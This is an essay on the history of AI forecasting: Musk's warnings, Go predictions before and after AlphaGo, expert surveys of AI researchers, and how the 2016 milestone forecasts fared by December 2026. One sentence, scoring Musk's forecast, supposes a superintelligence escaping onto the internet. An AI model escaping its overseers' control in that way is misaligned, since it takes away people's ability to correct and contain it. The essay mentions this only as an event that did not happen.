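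The complaint about imminence was a fair criticism of Musk's email and the headlines, but much less fair to Gates, who had said "a few decades", or to Hawking, who gave the BBC no date.

Lanier, a computer scientist, had a different objection that did not depend on timing. He argued that if somebody works out how to print cheap drones that kill people, it makes little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm controls them, because the harm comes from the drones. In his view, worrying about the algorithm distracts everyone from the political problem of controlling dangerous hardware. Muehlhauser replied that this was like thinking humans run the planet because of their muscles rather than their intelligence. Lanier's argument works for a single known weapon, but it is weaker for a system that could find or build weapons nobody had thought to control.

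Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called Musk's fears "hysterical" in Germany in early 2016, according to an email from The New York Times to Musk's office that is now in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Zuckerberg said that some people "fearmonger" about AI, and that a disaster from it was "farfetched" and much less likely than one from widespread disease or violence. He thought machines would stay subservient "unless we really mess something up". Musk answered that every powerful technology can do harm as well as good, and that he had helped to create OpenAI so that no single company or person would control AI.

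Zuckerberg gave no date either. His comparison with disease has held up so far, since the Covid-19 pandemic began less than four years later. But he conceded most of Musk's concern by adding "unless we really mess something up," because Musk was worried that somebody might do that.

### Starting early on a distant risk

Muehlhauser thought both sides paid too much attention to whether AI was close. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), he wrote that the case for working on the risk did not assume human-level AI was coming soon. He expected the safety work to take several decades of research and coordination, as with climate change. Thirty years of work would have to begin by 2020 if human-level AI arrives in 2050, or by 2045 if it arrives in 2075.

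Russell, Dewey and Tegmark compared the research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. Someone with a 1% chance of losing a $300,000 house has an expected loss of $3,000, so a policy costing less than that is worth buying on average. Likewise, the probability of harm from AI only has to be large enough to justify the cost of the research, which was tiny in 2015, when only a handful of people were working on the problem.

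But research on machines that don't exist yet may turn out to be useless, whereas an insurance policy reliably pays out. Muehlhauser admitted that the technical problems might look less daunting after a few more decades of AI research, or that the world might deal with the danger when it came closer, as it had with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The argument is right that a risk can deserve work without being near, but whether this work was worth starting in 2015 depended on how much anyone could learn about advanced AI before it existed.

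### Musk's ten-year limit

Musk's five-year period ended in November 2019 without incident. Byron Reese, looking back at Musk's comment in an article for Entrepreneur, thought human-like AI was a century or more away, an estimate that now looks too long. Musk's ten-year period ended in November 2024.

Musk's comment most naturally means that something seriously dangerous involving general AI would happen by the deadline. On that reading he was wrong, because no general AI had caused a disaster by then and no superintelligence had escaped onto the internet. Narrow AI had done harm, for example when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, but Musk had excluded narrow AI from his warning.

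Musk gave no probability, but "at most" suggests he was nearly sure. If it meant 95%, his Brier score is (0.95 − 0)² = 0.90, close to the worst possible. In Muehlhauser's survey figures, the scientists' median answer gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2024, the same year as Musk's limit. That forecast would get a much better score of 0.01.

Musk's forecast can be read more charitably. He wrote that the *risk* of something dangerous fell within ten years, which could mean only that a disaster would become possible by then. That may well have been true, but a decade without a disaster could not have refuted it. Another reading counts lesser dangers. One forum member was prepared to call Musk right if programs became better than people at captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, because he expected that to wreck anonymous communication online. Programs did become better at captchas,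 but this did not wreck anonymous communication.

Musk later chose another year, saying he would be surprised if there was no AGI by 2029.

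## Go forecasts before AlphaGo and what its victory was taken to show

Most forecasts of human-level AI are hard to score because people still disagree about whether it has arrived, but forecasts about the board game Go are easier. From the 1990s on, scientists and programmers publicly predicted when a computer would beat the best human players, and DeepMind's AlphaGo did so in March 2016 by beating Lee Sedol. Several well-known forecasts gave dates that were years or decades too late. Some people took this as a warning that human-level AI could also arrive earlier than expected, while others thought people could learn little about it from a board game.

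### Why the methods that won at chess failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They capture each other's stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules are simpler than those of chess, but the approach that worked for chess did not work for Go.

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, listed the legal moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on as far as time allowed. It then scored each final position with a fairly simple formula that counted a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, with adjustments for where the pieces stood. It chose the move that led to the best score if the opponent also played well.

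Go has far too many positions to search. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn and a Go player about 200, according to The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997). Looking four moves ahead therefore means examining about 1.5 million positions (35⁴) in chess but 1.6 billion (200⁴) in Go. At twelve moves, Deep Blue's usual depth, the full tree of positions is over a billion times larger in Go than in chess. Programs can safely skip most of the tree, but the newspaper still estimated that a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead in Go.

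Even then the search would have been useless, because nobody had a formula for scoring the final positions. All stones are alike, and what matters is whether a group of them is "alive", meaning that the opponent can't capture it, which can depend on a single stone. Strong players recognise living groups from experience and often can't explain how. David Fotland, who wrote one of the best programs of the 1990s, gave it about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas by hand, but no one produced a strong program this way. At the end of 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, won two games out of three against young trainee professionals, but only with a head start of 11 stones, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

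### Forecasts from 1997 to early 2016

The most famous Go forecast came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton and a fan of the game. He told The New York Times in 1997 that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of practice. That was a fair description of the programs of 1997, but it gave no indication of how fast they were improving.

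Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, thought chess methods could work for Go. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he predicted that a machine of world-champion strength could be built within ten years. Chess programs already dropped a move once they knew another was better, which cuts the effective number of choices per turn to about its square root. Hsu added a method for abandoning lines in which one side is so far ahead that it could skip a turn and still be ahead. He argued that the two methods together cut the number to about its fourth root. Go's 200 or so choices per turn would then shrink to just under 4, compared with about 6 for the square root of chess's 35, so the Go tree would grow no faster than Deep Blue's chess tree had.

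Working out which groups were alive would still require searching up to a million extra positions for every final position. Hsu expected to handle this with a machine a million times faster than Deep Blue. He counted on a factor of 100 each from better chips, running 480 of them together, and ten more years of progress in chip-making.

Meanwhile, other programmers had found a way to avoid scoring positions. In Monte Carlo tree search, which they began applying to Go around 2005, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, and repeats this many thousands of times. If random games that start with move A end in a win 73% of the time, and those that start with move B only 54%, then A is probably better. The program plays more of these games from the moves that are doing well, so it explores promising lines more deeply. Three researchers in Canada and Ireland explained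 the method in a 2014 IEEE Spectrum article, *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* One of them, Jonathan Schaeffer, found it plausible that a computer would soon beat the top players, though ten years earlier he had not expected this to happen in his lifetime.

A show of hands in June 2012 was much more pessimistic. It took place at the Association for Computing Machinery's celebration of the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, which 33 winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, were due to attend. During a panel, someone asked when computers would win at Go. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system and pioneered computer chess, answered first. He recalled that other chess programmers had been far too optimistic around 1980, and he was very pessimistic about Go. His own forecast for chess had been 2011, which was 14 years too late. The questioner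 then called out periods from about 90 years down to ten. People laughed when one man raised his hand for less than ten years, but computers won in less than four.

The others' answers are hard to interpret. Some people seem to have understood "90 years" as "within 90 years" and others as "about 90 years from now". Anyone who expected a win in eight or nine years could have raised a hand at "ten years" and lowered it at "less than ten". Many people in the room never voted, and not everyone there had won the award. The vote shows a pessimistic mood, but it was not a proper survey.

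Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, was better informed than almost anyone. In 2014 a reporter asked him when a machine would beat a professional without a head start. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said, adding that he didn't like to make predictions. In *The Mystery of Go* (2014), the reporter wrote that even this might be too optimistic. A reader of a blog that reprinted parts of the article asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, though he expected this to produce interesting play but not to match the best programs.

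David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion, had correctly predicted that a program would first beat a reigning world chess champion in 1997. He had been predicting about 2035 for Go. He explained in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that strong Go players can't say why one position is better than another, so programmers could not get the knowledge they needed from them. "Well, I was wrong," he wrote in February 2016. He had assumed that experts would have to put their knowledge into words, but AlphaGo learnt it from their moves.

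Others expected the win sooner. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in playing strength, which put the win four years away. Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said in early 2015 that the win would take five years at most. Both forecasts appear in a blog post by Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student who studied AI forecasting.

| Year of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Compared with March 2016 |
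|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Hut | A hundred years or more | At least 81 years late |
| 2007 | Hsu | Possible within ten years | Correct |
| 2011 | Yamashita | About 2015 | A year early |
| 2014 | Coulom | Maybe ten years | About eight years late |
| 2015 | Bowling | Five years at most | Correct |
| Until 2016 | Levy | About 2035 | About 19 years late |

Hsu was right about the date but wrong to say that Monte Carlo techniques "won't play a significant role" in beating the best humans, since AlphaGo used them.

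### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks. DeepMind trained them in three stages:

1. **Copying experts.** A "policy network" took in a position and gave each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server, until it picked the expert's actual move 57% of the time.
2. **Self-play.** The policy network then played against earlier versions of itself. After a win, training made the moves it had chosen more likely, and after a loss, less likely. The improved network beat the original in over 80% of games.
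3. **Judging positions.** DeepMind had the improved network play millions more games against itself, and took one position from each. A "value network" learnt from these positions to estimate who would win. Taking many positions from the same game would have let it memorise games instead of learning to judge positions.

During a match, AlphaGo used the networks to guide its search. At each step down the tree, it chose the move with the highest *Q* + *u*. *Q* is the average result of the tries that have gone through that move so far, and *u* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. If the policy network gives one move 50% and another 1%, the first move's bonus after 49 tries equals the second's before any, because 0.5/50 = 0.01/1. AlphaGo therefore concentrated on moves an expert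 might play, but eventually tried unlikely ones too.

When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate of it with the result of one fast game played from there to the end. It used the average to update *Q* for every move that had led there. When its time was up, it played the move it had tried most often. This is safer than playing the move with the best average, because seven wins in ten tries is much weaker evidence than 65,000 in 100,000.

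In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, though Fan won two of the five faster informal games. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. That March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. Hassabis (2026) recalled in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. In the fourth game AlphaGo played some strange, bad moves and lost.

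### How far ahead of the trend it was

After the Fan Hui match, many people repeated that experts had thought such a win was at least a decade away. Some researchers were surprised, including Francesca Rossi of IBM, who said "we did not expect this to happen so soon" (Conn 2016, *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*). But in a post on 28 February 2016, Brundage replied that he knew of no rigorous attempt to find out what experts thought. (The survey of AI researchers later that year included a Go question, but AlphaGo had already won by then.) He thought the "decade away" claim relied on a few quotable people like Coulom, and that extending the trend in playing strength would have been a better guide.

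Go ranks make it fairly easy to measure a program's progress. Amateurs start in the kyu ranks, count down to 1 kyu, and then count up from 1 dan. Each rank is worth about one stone of head start. Programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, according to MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, a summary of a 2013 report by Katja Grace. The trend looks slower if it starts from Handtalk, which played at about 6 kyu at the end of 1997. By June 2012 the program Zen had reached 5 dan on an internet server, a gain of ten stones in fourteen and a half years, or about 0.7 a year.

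The best humans were less than five stones stronger than Zen. At one stone a year, a program would have closed a five-stone gap in 2017, and at 0.7 a year, in 2019. Ranks on different servers don't match exactly, and an error of a stone or two would move these dates by one to three years. Still, AlphaGo seems to have been ahead of the trend by a few years at most. On the day of DeepMind's announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of trend. He cited DeepMind's paper, in which the company had said only that people thought the feat was a decade away.

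Brundage attributed much of the remaining gap to hardware and effort. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its rival program. DeepMind also tested AlphaGo with different amounts of hardware and rated each version on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The smallest version, with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, scored around 2200, which Brundage thought only slightly better than the best older programs. The largest, with 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, scored well over 3000. The extra hardware alone added more than 800 points, and an 800-point lead means winning about 99 games in 100.

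New ideas mattered too, since AlphaGo's networks could match the best older programs without search. But Brundage's argument led to a successful prediction. He extrapolated the relationship between hardware and playing strength to the longer thinking time of the Seoul match, which gave a rating of about 3500, roughly Lee's level. On 1 March he gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and a 90% chance that one side would win 4–1 or 5–0. Just before the match, the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus also favoured AlphaGo, at 65% and 64%.

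### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo had first been trained on human games, so nobody knew how much of its strength came from them. In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which used none. It began with random play and had a single network that gave both move probabilities and an estimate of who would win.

For every move in its practice games, AlphaGo Zero ran a search guided by the network. DeepMind then trained the network to match what the search had found. Apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, the loss was:

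(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

The first part is small when the network's estimate *v* is close to the game's actual result *z*. The second is small when its move probabilities *p* are close to *π*, the share of the search that went to each move. The network plays better with search than without it, so the search always provided stronger play to learn from, and it improved as the network did.

The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) reported that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The training took an enormous amount of computation. In *A big step for AI*, the computer scientist Satinder Singh called AlphaGo's need for expert games its "one important caveat", and AlphaGo Zero did not need them. In December AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess. It played Stockfish,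 a leading chess program, and won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. A University of Alberta course page lists the result with the question of whether Stockfish had the same computing resources.

### Whether Go said anything about general AI

Yudkowsky, who had long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, wrote in January 2016 that AlphaGo, unlike Deep Blue, was a sign that little time was left. He argued that people play Go largely by intuition, which they acquire with a brain that can learn almost anything. If a fairly simple network could acquire a similar intuition, and a similar network could learn dozens of Atari games, then general learning might be less complicated than most people supposed.

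The AI researchers whom Conn quoted that month were impressed but more restrained. Rossi thought the techniques were general enough to use outside games. Bart Selman of Cornell considered AlphaGo a bigger advance in AI than Deep Blue. Stuart Russell of Berkeley found it hard to say whether the event was as big as Kasparov's defeat, because Fan was not the world champion. None of them connected the result with human-level AI. A network that has mastered Go can do nothing else, and Brundage cautioned that DeepMind had found general ways to build narrow systems but had not built a general one.

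Go also suits learning programs unusually well. Each game has a clear result to learn from, which the doubters at DeepMind and Google considered rare outside games. The rules are exact, and both players see the whole board.

Ten years later, Hassabis traces many of DeepMind's later systems to AlphaGo. The most closely related is AlphaProof, which combined a language model with AlphaZero's methods and helped reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AlphaProof writes proofs in a formal language, so a computer can check whether they are correct, just as it can check who has won a game of Go. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is less closely related because it learnt from structures that scientists had already worked out in laboratories.

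So the method spread most directly to problems that resemble Go. Hassabis calls DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized" and looks to Gemini, Google's general model, for other problems. Like its competitors, Gemini learnt first from a vast amount of human writing. This is closer to AlphaGo's first stage, which used human games, than to AlphaGo Zero, whose success without human examples has not carried over to general AI.

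Yudkowsky was right about the broader point, though, since fairly simple networks did learn language, mathematics and much else. He had also said the next sign might be a sudden jump in machine programming, to things people had considered impossibly difficult for AI. Language models began writing useful code about five years later, and by 2026 they were completing software tasks that take people many hours. This looks more like fast, continuous progress than one sudden jump.

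### One company far ahead

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, also used the match to reopen his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI project could suddenly leave everyone else behind, an event they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought one group with a big insight could do it. Hanson expected progress to come from many firms that traded parts and expertise, and doubted that an AI's architecture, or basic design, would matter so much.

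DeepMind seemed to fit Yudkowsky's account. As far as he knew, it had not worked with any of the companies that sold Go programs, and had used few of the refinements other programmers had built up over the years. AlphaGo went from beating the European champion to beating Lee in five months. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) thought its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was further evidence for his side because it was stronger and simpler.

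Hanson answered the 2016 argument in *How Different AGI Software*. He agreed that a small, secretive team can sometimes make a valuable advance, but wrote that such large advances are rare and that most of the value usually comes from many small ones found through detailed practice. A single large advance in one game doesn't refute a claim about what usually happens. DeepMind's insight also wasn't entirely its own. Monte Carlo tree search was public, and the University of Alberta notes that researchers in Edinburgh independently trained a network to predict expert moves at about the same time.

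DeepMind's lead in Go did not last, either. Within about two years of the match in Seoul, Tencent and Facebook both had programs that could beat top professionals. In general AI, several companies have stayed fairly close together, which so far favours Hanson. But Yudkowsky was closer to the truth on architecture. Some years later, Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, pointed out in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2017 post that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had also beaten more specialised systems with a simple design and a great deal of computing power.

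### The human range

Yudkowsky also argued that human-level ability is a narrow band, which AI crosses quickly on its way from far worse than humans to far better. He joked that AIs had been about as good as the best Go players for "a week in late January".

How quickly AI crosses the human range depends on which humans one has in mind. Go programs took over thirty years to get from beginner level to beating the best professionals, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. They crossed only the top of the range in months, and top players are close together in strength. General AI systems have now spent several years better than most people at some tasks and worse at others. Yudkowsky has since said that reality went even further in his direction than he had argued, because simple systems improved so much with more computing power. But he has also said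 this makes it more plausible that AI could stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence.

After Lee won the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a caveat to his essay that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs". He expected later programs to show whether such flaws would disappear. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. He slowly encircled one of its groups while playing decoy moves elsewhere on the board. Researchers had found this trick by training another program to look for weaknesses.

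## Surveys of AI researchers from 2012 to 2019

*Forecasting AI Progress* counts 19 surveys of experts about human-level AI, the oldest from 1972. The best known is the one that Katja Grace and four colleagues ran in May and June 2016, a couple of months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Their paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years, or by 2061. But that date depends a good deal on who answered, how Grace's team worded the question, and how they combined the answers.

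### Which experts to ask

In 2006, AI researchers met at Dartmouth College to mark fifty years since the workshop that named their field. The organisers asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never. Six years later, a survey by Müller and Bostrom found a median estimate of 2040 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), though it differed from the Dartmouth poll in both its wording and its respondents.

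Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. The largest group of respondents, with 72 replies, had just attended a conference in Oxford on artificial general intelligence (AGI), so they worked on the idea or at least took it seriously. Their median forecast was 2040. The median was 2048 among people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 among both members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. The AGI group also had the highest response rate, at 65%, compared with 29% for the most-cited authors and 10% for the Greek association's members. It made up over 40% of the sample and lowered the overall median to 2040.

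Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, thought this biased the result toward early dates. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017), he used the same definition of HLMI but surveyed researchers who had published at mainstream AI and robotics conferences. The median forecast was 2061 among 200 AI experts and 2065 among 101 robotics experts. Among 548 readers of a news article about a poker program, it was 2039. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given answers closer to those of the readers than to those of Walsh's experts.

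The AGI group doesn't explain the whole gap. Even the most-cited authors in the earlier survey said 2050, eleven years before Walsh's AI experts. The answer format may explain some of the rest. Müller and Bostrom let people pick any year up to 5000, while Walsh offered six dates from 2025 to 2100, plus "after 2100" and "never", and estimated the medians by drawing a line between the nearest dates. His experts' median for a 90% chance of HLMI was 2109 in AI and 2118 in robotics. Both are later than the last date he offered, so they must depend on what he assumed "after 2100" meant.

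### How Grace's team built the 45-year forecast

Grace's team wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) responded. To avoid attracting only people with strong views, the team left the subject out of the invitation and paid people to take part. They also looked up a sample of non-respondents, who had been in the field somewhat longer (11.1 years on average, against 8.6 for respondents) and had more citations, but were otherwise similar.

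Each respondent gave three numbers. Half of them gave the number of years until HLMI was 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. To turn three points into a full forecast, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Like the log-normal that Legg used, it starts at zero and has a long tail to the right. Two numbers fix it, a shape and a scale *θ*. When the shape is 2, the chance of HLMI within *t* years is:

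*F*(*t*) = 1 − (1 + *t*/*θ*) e^(−*t*/*θ*)

The median answers were 15 years for a 10% chance, 40 years for 50% and 100 years for 90%. For someone who gave these answers, the formula with *θ* = 24 gives close to the same probabilities, with 13% at 15 years, 50% at 40 and 92% at 100. In practice, a computer tries many shapes and scales and keeps the pair with the smallest sum of squared errors.

The team then averaged everyone's curves year by year, which can produce a forecast that nobody holds. If one person is certain that HLMI will arrive in 20 years and another is certain that it will take 100, the average gives a 50% chance that it will have arrived by any given year in between. Averaging probably explains part of why the published forecast gives a 10% chance within nine years, when the median respondent put the 10% point at 15 years. A few people who thought HLMI was very close can be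 enough to raise the early part of the average.

*Forecasting AI Progress* instead takes the median shape and the median scale, and gets a 50% date of 2058 from the same 2016 answers. That date changes only slightly, but the curve is noticeably steeper, so the early and late dates move more. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* rates the effect of switching to medians as high, with very low confidence that it is an improvement. Using a more flexible curve than the gamma made almost no difference. The gamma curve also always reaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent someone who thinks HLMI may never come.

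### Asia and North America

The most striking difference among the respondents was related to where they had taken their first degree, not to their expertise. Those who had taken it in Asia gave a combined forecast of 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had taken it in North America. For China and the United States alone, the medians were 28 and 76 years. Many of those who had studied in Asia were working elsewhere by 2016, so this is not simply a difference between laboratories.

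Grace and colleagues used a regression on the logarithm of each person's median number of years to test whether other factors explained the gap between researchers with Asian and North American degrees. After allowing for gender, seniority, citations and the version of the question, those with North American degrees still gave medians about 2.9 times as long (a coefficient of 1.05, and e^1.05 ≈ 2.9). Seniority and citations had no clear effect. The 2019 survey found the same pattern, with Asian graduates giving timelines about half as long as North American graduates.

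Nobody has a good explanation for why the forecasts varied more with where respondents went to university than with how long they had worked in the field. This casts some doubt on the idea that the forecasts come from technical knowledge, because a long career should then matter more. A third of the respondents also said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about when HLMI would arrive.

### What the wording did

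In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), researchers asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 40 years, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. The second median should have been 50% if the wording made no difference. Asking for a year may suggest that the chance will reach 50% at some point, whereas asking for a probability leaves people free to give a low one.

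The surveys by Müller and Bostrom and by Walsh asked only for years, which gives earlier dates than asking for probabilities. Grace's team averaged the results of both versions, so part of the gap between their estimate of 2061 and Müller and Bostrom's 2040 comes from the question format.

Asking about jobs had a much larger effect. Some respondents were asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and their combined forecast gave a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years. The 50% forecast was 77 years later than the one for HLMI, but a machine that can do every task can do every job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. The median answer for the chance within twenty years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

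The order of the questions may be responsible. Before the question about full automation, these respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then named an existing job that they thought would be among the last automated. Their median for that job was 100 years. They had just been thinking about the hardest case, while the people asked about "every task" had no particular task in mind. The median for automating AI researchers was 50 years, ten years longer than the median for machines doing every task.

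The answers about jobs involved more thought, which is a reason to trust them more, but respondents may also have been imagining jobs that they wouldn't want a machine to do, which is different from jobs that a machine couldn't do. Respondents also didn't seem to know how divided they were, since more than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about HLMI.

### The surveys of 2018 and 2019

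Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, avoided terms like AGI and HLMI. In the summer of 2018 they asked people at three AI conferences what share of the tasks that humans are paid to do could be automated. The median answers were 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AI systems collectively doing 90% of tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. One of the conferences was about human-level AI, and its attendees again gave earlier dates than the other respondents.

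The 2019 survey, by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, used authors from the same two conferences as Grace's team.

| Survey | Who answered | What machines must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 machine learning authors | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
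| Walsh, early 2017 | 200 AI experts and 101 robotics experts | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 people at three AI conferences | 90% of paid tasks, as well as a typical human | 2043 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | 296 machine learning authors | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |

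(Two other exercises are harder to compare: a 2016 poll by Oren Etzioni, which asked about superintelligence, and the dates that Martin Ford collected for a 2018 book of interviews, which averaged 2099.)

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked about machines that could do 90% of tasks, rather than every task as in 2016. Judging by the 2018 survey, this easier definition should have brought the date forward by a couple of decades, but it hardly moved, from 2058 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2019 one. Either researchers had become more pessimistic in three years, or they paid little attention to the definition.

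There is weak evidence for pessimism. Zhang's team surveyed the 2016 respondents again, using the old, harder definition, and could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. The median forecast in that group moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the shift was not statistically significant. The same survey's forecasts for particular achievements moved earlier. In 2016, researchers expected an AI to write a New York Times best-seller in 2059, and in 2019 they expected it in 2034.

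### Scoring the 32 milestones

Grace's team also asked about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving theorems. Each person answered about four. A milestone counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year if it chose to. Many of the median dates fell within ten years, so people could check those forecasts long before HLMI.

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (February 2023), Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, when the researchers had expected about nine. He also averaged the forecasts' Brier scores, which are the squared differences between forecast and outcome. Someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

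Levermore checked which forecasts fell within 5.5 years of the survey, to allow for the year that a laboratory might need. He then rounded each one down to the nearest probability on the form. Researchers had given a 90% chance that a program would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker within 5.5 years, and one beat top professionals in 2019, so that forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. They had given AI a 50% chance of beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds within four years and a 90% chance within six. That forecast rounds down to 50%, so it scores 0.25 whether or not AI succeeds. They had given AI a 10% chance of matching the best students in the Putnam, a notoriously hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, within 15 years. Levermore treated such distant forecasts as 10%, and since no AI had done it by 2023, this one also scores 0.01.

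The researchers' overall score was 0.19, or 0.21 in the revised version of Levermore (2023), after Levermore changed his mind about two milestones. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner. Levermore concluded that they had done fairly well.

The researchers' score of 0.21 is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 milestones would happen could have matched it by giving each a 31% chance. But nobody knew that number in 2016, and the rounding made the researchers look worse than they were. When Levermore shuffled their dates at random among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, so they had some idea of which ones would come first. His judgments of which milestones had been reached were partly subjective, and he thought the true number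 could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

A few months later the blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same list. He found that six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six came later, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling". He also looked at Grace's repeat of the survey in the summer of 2022, which used the same wording. The new respondents expected the poker milestone in 2027, eight years after a program had reached it. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five more milestones that the respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

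Alexander suspected that many people, rather than forecasting a date, were saying "about six years" because it sounds reasonable in any year for a problem that seems hard but not impossible. Language models took off in 2022, which made that answer look prescient if given in 2016 and foolish if given in 2022. The data partly support him. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later. It would have moved six years later if respondents had kept giving the same number of years.

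### The milestones in December 2026

The ten-year forecasts from 2016 have now come due. These are some of the clearer cases:

| Milestone | 50% date in the 2016 survey | Median chance within ten years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 70% | Met in 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 50% | Met in 2021 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical human | 2024 | 65% | Met in 2022 |
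| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 25% | Met by 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam | 2050 | 5% | Met in 2025 |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 2059 | 5% | Largely met in 2026 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2019 | 90% | Not met by mid-2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | 55% | Not met |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from a video of the screen | 2022 | 70% | Not met |
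| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 2034 | 10% | Not met |

The biggest errors were in mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human had scored 90. The problems were already public, so there is some doubt about that result, but little about the ability. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the July 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. A 5% forecast of something that happens has a Brier score of 0.90, so the Putnam forecast, which improved the researchers' score in 2023, would now make it much worse.

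The theorem milestone required an AI to come up with theorems worthy of top journals and prove them "routinely and autonomously". According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. People had posed most of these problems, and a mathematician worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, so on a strict reading AI may not have met the requirements to work autonomously and choose the theorems. But the proofs themselves go well beyond what the milestone required, and they came more than thirty years earlier than forecast.

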